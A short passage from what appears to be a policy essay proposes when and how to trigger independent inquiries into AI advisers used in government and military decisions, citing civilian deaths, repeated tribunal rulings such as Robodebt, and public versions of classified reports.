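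For AI advisers, the trigger for an inquiry could be a certain number of civilian deaths, or a third tribunal ruling against the same calculation. The second trigger would probably have started an inquiry into Robodebt well before 2019. The investigators should come from outside the chain of command and be able to question contractors, and their deadline should be counted from the date of the event. Armed forces have real secrets to protect, but a public version of the report can leave out how they obtained a satellite image and still state whether a commander overrode a warning. The threshold should not be too low, because an inquiry into every doubtful target in a campaign as large as the one against Iran would leave investigators with no time to examine the worst cases.
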